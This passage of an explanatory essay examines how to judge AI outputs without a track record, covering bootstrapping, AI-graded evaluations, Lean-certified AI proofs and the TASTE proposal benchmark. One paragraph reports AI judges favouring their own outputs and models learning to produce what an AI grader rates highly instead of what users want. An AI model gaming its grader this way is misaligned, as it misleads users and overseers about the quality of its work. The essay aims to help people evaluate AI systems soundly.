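
A user with no record might try to build one from the system's own outputs. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel used a story about a driver called Roxanne to show what is wrong with this. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Roxanne looks at her petrol gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She trusts the gauge, so she believes that the tank is full.
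3. She concludes that the gauge's reading matched the contents of the tank.
4. She does this many times and finds a match every time.
5. She infers that the gauge always matches the tank, and so that it is reliable.

She never looks in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that it can't give her a good reason to trust the gauge. Philosophers raised it as a problem for reliabilism, which seems to permit each step. If the gauge is reliable, her belief about the tank in step 2 comes from a reliable process, even though she has no evidence that the process is reliable.

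Her record of matches is no evidence that the gauge works. She takes her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two would match every time, even if the gauge had been stuck on "full" for a year. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand matches give her no reason to change her confidence in the gauge.

Stewart Cohen raised a related worry about what he called easy knowledge. Someone sees that a table looks red, concludes that it is red, and then concludes that it isn't a white table under red lights. The last step follows logically, but a white table under red lights would look the same, so looking at the table can't have ruled that out.

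A hospital could make Roxanne's mistake by accident. Suppose it scores the X-ray system against the diagnosis in each patient's file. For 800 of 1,000 patients, the physician copied the system's report into the file. For the other 200 she ordered a CT scan, and the system was right on 170. The system's reports match the files in 970 cases, which suggests an accuracy of 97%, but only the CT scans tested the system, and it was right in 85% of those cases. Asking a language model whether it is sure of its answer has the same weakness if it would output "yes" whether or not the answer was right.

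### When one model grades another

Using a second model as the grader avoids the most obvious circle, since the answer and the grade come from different sources. Whether the grades are worth anything depends on a condition that Goldman states for human experts. Let X(H) mean that the first expert believes H, and Y(H) that the second does. The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if

p(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > p(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

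The second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If agreement is equally likely in both cases, Goldman calls the second expert a non-discriminating reflector. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is very reliable, a thousand followers add nothing to his own opinion. Two models that learned from much the same text could come close to this on the mistakes they share.

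A grader can also fail by approving nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well language models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, with experts' judgements as one of its standards. With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, passed all of the sound proposals but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. If half of another model's proposals were sound, this grader would approve 97% of all the proposals, and an approved proposal would have only a 51% chance of being sound. With a more aggressive prompt, it passed 74.4% of the sound proposals and rejected 55.6% of the unsound ones. It would then approve 59% of the other model's proposals, and an approved proposal would have a 63% chance of being sound.

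If someone has tested the grader on cases with known answers, it is possible to correct for its leniency. Let a be the share of good outputs it approves and b the share of bad ones. Then

true share of good outputs = (approval rate − b) / (a − b).

The correction is practical only when a and b are far apart. With the ordinary prompt they differ by 0.054, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate shifts the estimate by about 19 points. With the aggressive prompt, the same error shifts the estimate by about 3 points.

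Newer AI graders are better at many things, but not clearly more impartial. Most of the effects that Queen and Zou retested had faded, but AI judges' preference for their own outputs was one of three that had grown stronger. A model may also learn to produce what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. That is one writer's impression, but it is a good reason not to use the same grader to train a model and to measure its record.

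A user should therefore find out how often any AI grader has been right on cases that someone checked by other means, just as she would for the system it grades. A few dozen such cases, chosen at random, can be more informative than thousands of AI grades.

### Proofs that need no track record

Mathematicians can sometimes check an answer with a method that almost never passes a wrong one. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete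 proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). His reasons for believing it anyway were that it had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone over it and understood it. Neither reason depends on how often the model had been right before.

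This isn't bootstrapping, because Lean applies fixed rules of logic and takes nothing on the model's word. Suppose only one in 100 of a model's attempted proofs is correct, and that the checker passes every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million. The odds that an accepted proof is correct are then

1/99 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,000 to 1.

A strange explanation with a ratio of 6 would leave the odds at about 1,700 to 1. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

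The quality of the writing can matter little by comparison. Someone who judged two other proofs by their explanations would have accepted the wrong one and rejected the right one. In 2019, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released an attempted proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, remarked that their 19 pages looked "very approachable and clear" and used the ideas he expected to see, but the proof turned out to be fallacious. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for many years. She compared the paper to the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and found it so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

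A certificate covers a theorem but not any practical conclusions from it, so a rationale that draws such conclusions still needs checking. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist.

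### Research proposals and expert opinion

No program can check whether a research proposal is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is an attempt to measure how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, where a project's value may not be clear for years or may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. The only standard available was the opinion of experienced researchers. Some of the medical records also used expert opinion as the standard, but research proposals have no equivalent of a biopsy to check that opinion against.

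Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferences in these pairs an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

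These figures measure agreement, and turning them into accuracy takes some assumptions. Suppose each pair has a right answer, every expert finds it with the same probability e, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

e² + (1 − e)² = 0.77,

which makes e about 87%. A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and a model that matches 60% would be right on about 64% of pairs. If the experts share a mistaken fashion, however, they could agree just as often and be right much less.

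Some pairs may have no right answer, because researchers give different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. These differences caused 21% of disagreements in the recorded discussions, and no experiment can settle them. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which a future experiment might settle. A further 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to correct.

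Experimental results can replace opinion for part of the job of judging research, and Baig and colleagues cite other studies that measure research taste this way. The low scores on TASTE show that models don't yet predict what these researchers prefer, on a small set of pairs. A model could do badly on TASTE and still predict results well, so the scores don't show that models are poor judges of research in general.

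Suppose a research manager asks a model like Fable 5 to choose between two proposals, and its rationale looks wrong to her. If the model's record is only 60%, a flaw only 1.5 times as common with wrong choices as with right ones is enough to bring the odds to even. She could check whether the model favoured the proposal that best answered the question that had prompted it. The models Baig and colleagues tested often did this, although their instructions told them not to focus on it. Removing the question raised the models' agreement with the researchers by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Showing the two proposals in the opposite order could also shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

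The manager can run both tests herself in a few minutes. If the model changes its choice when she swaps the order or leaves out the question, she should ignore the choice and ask a colleague who hasn't seen it, or pay for a small pilot of each project.
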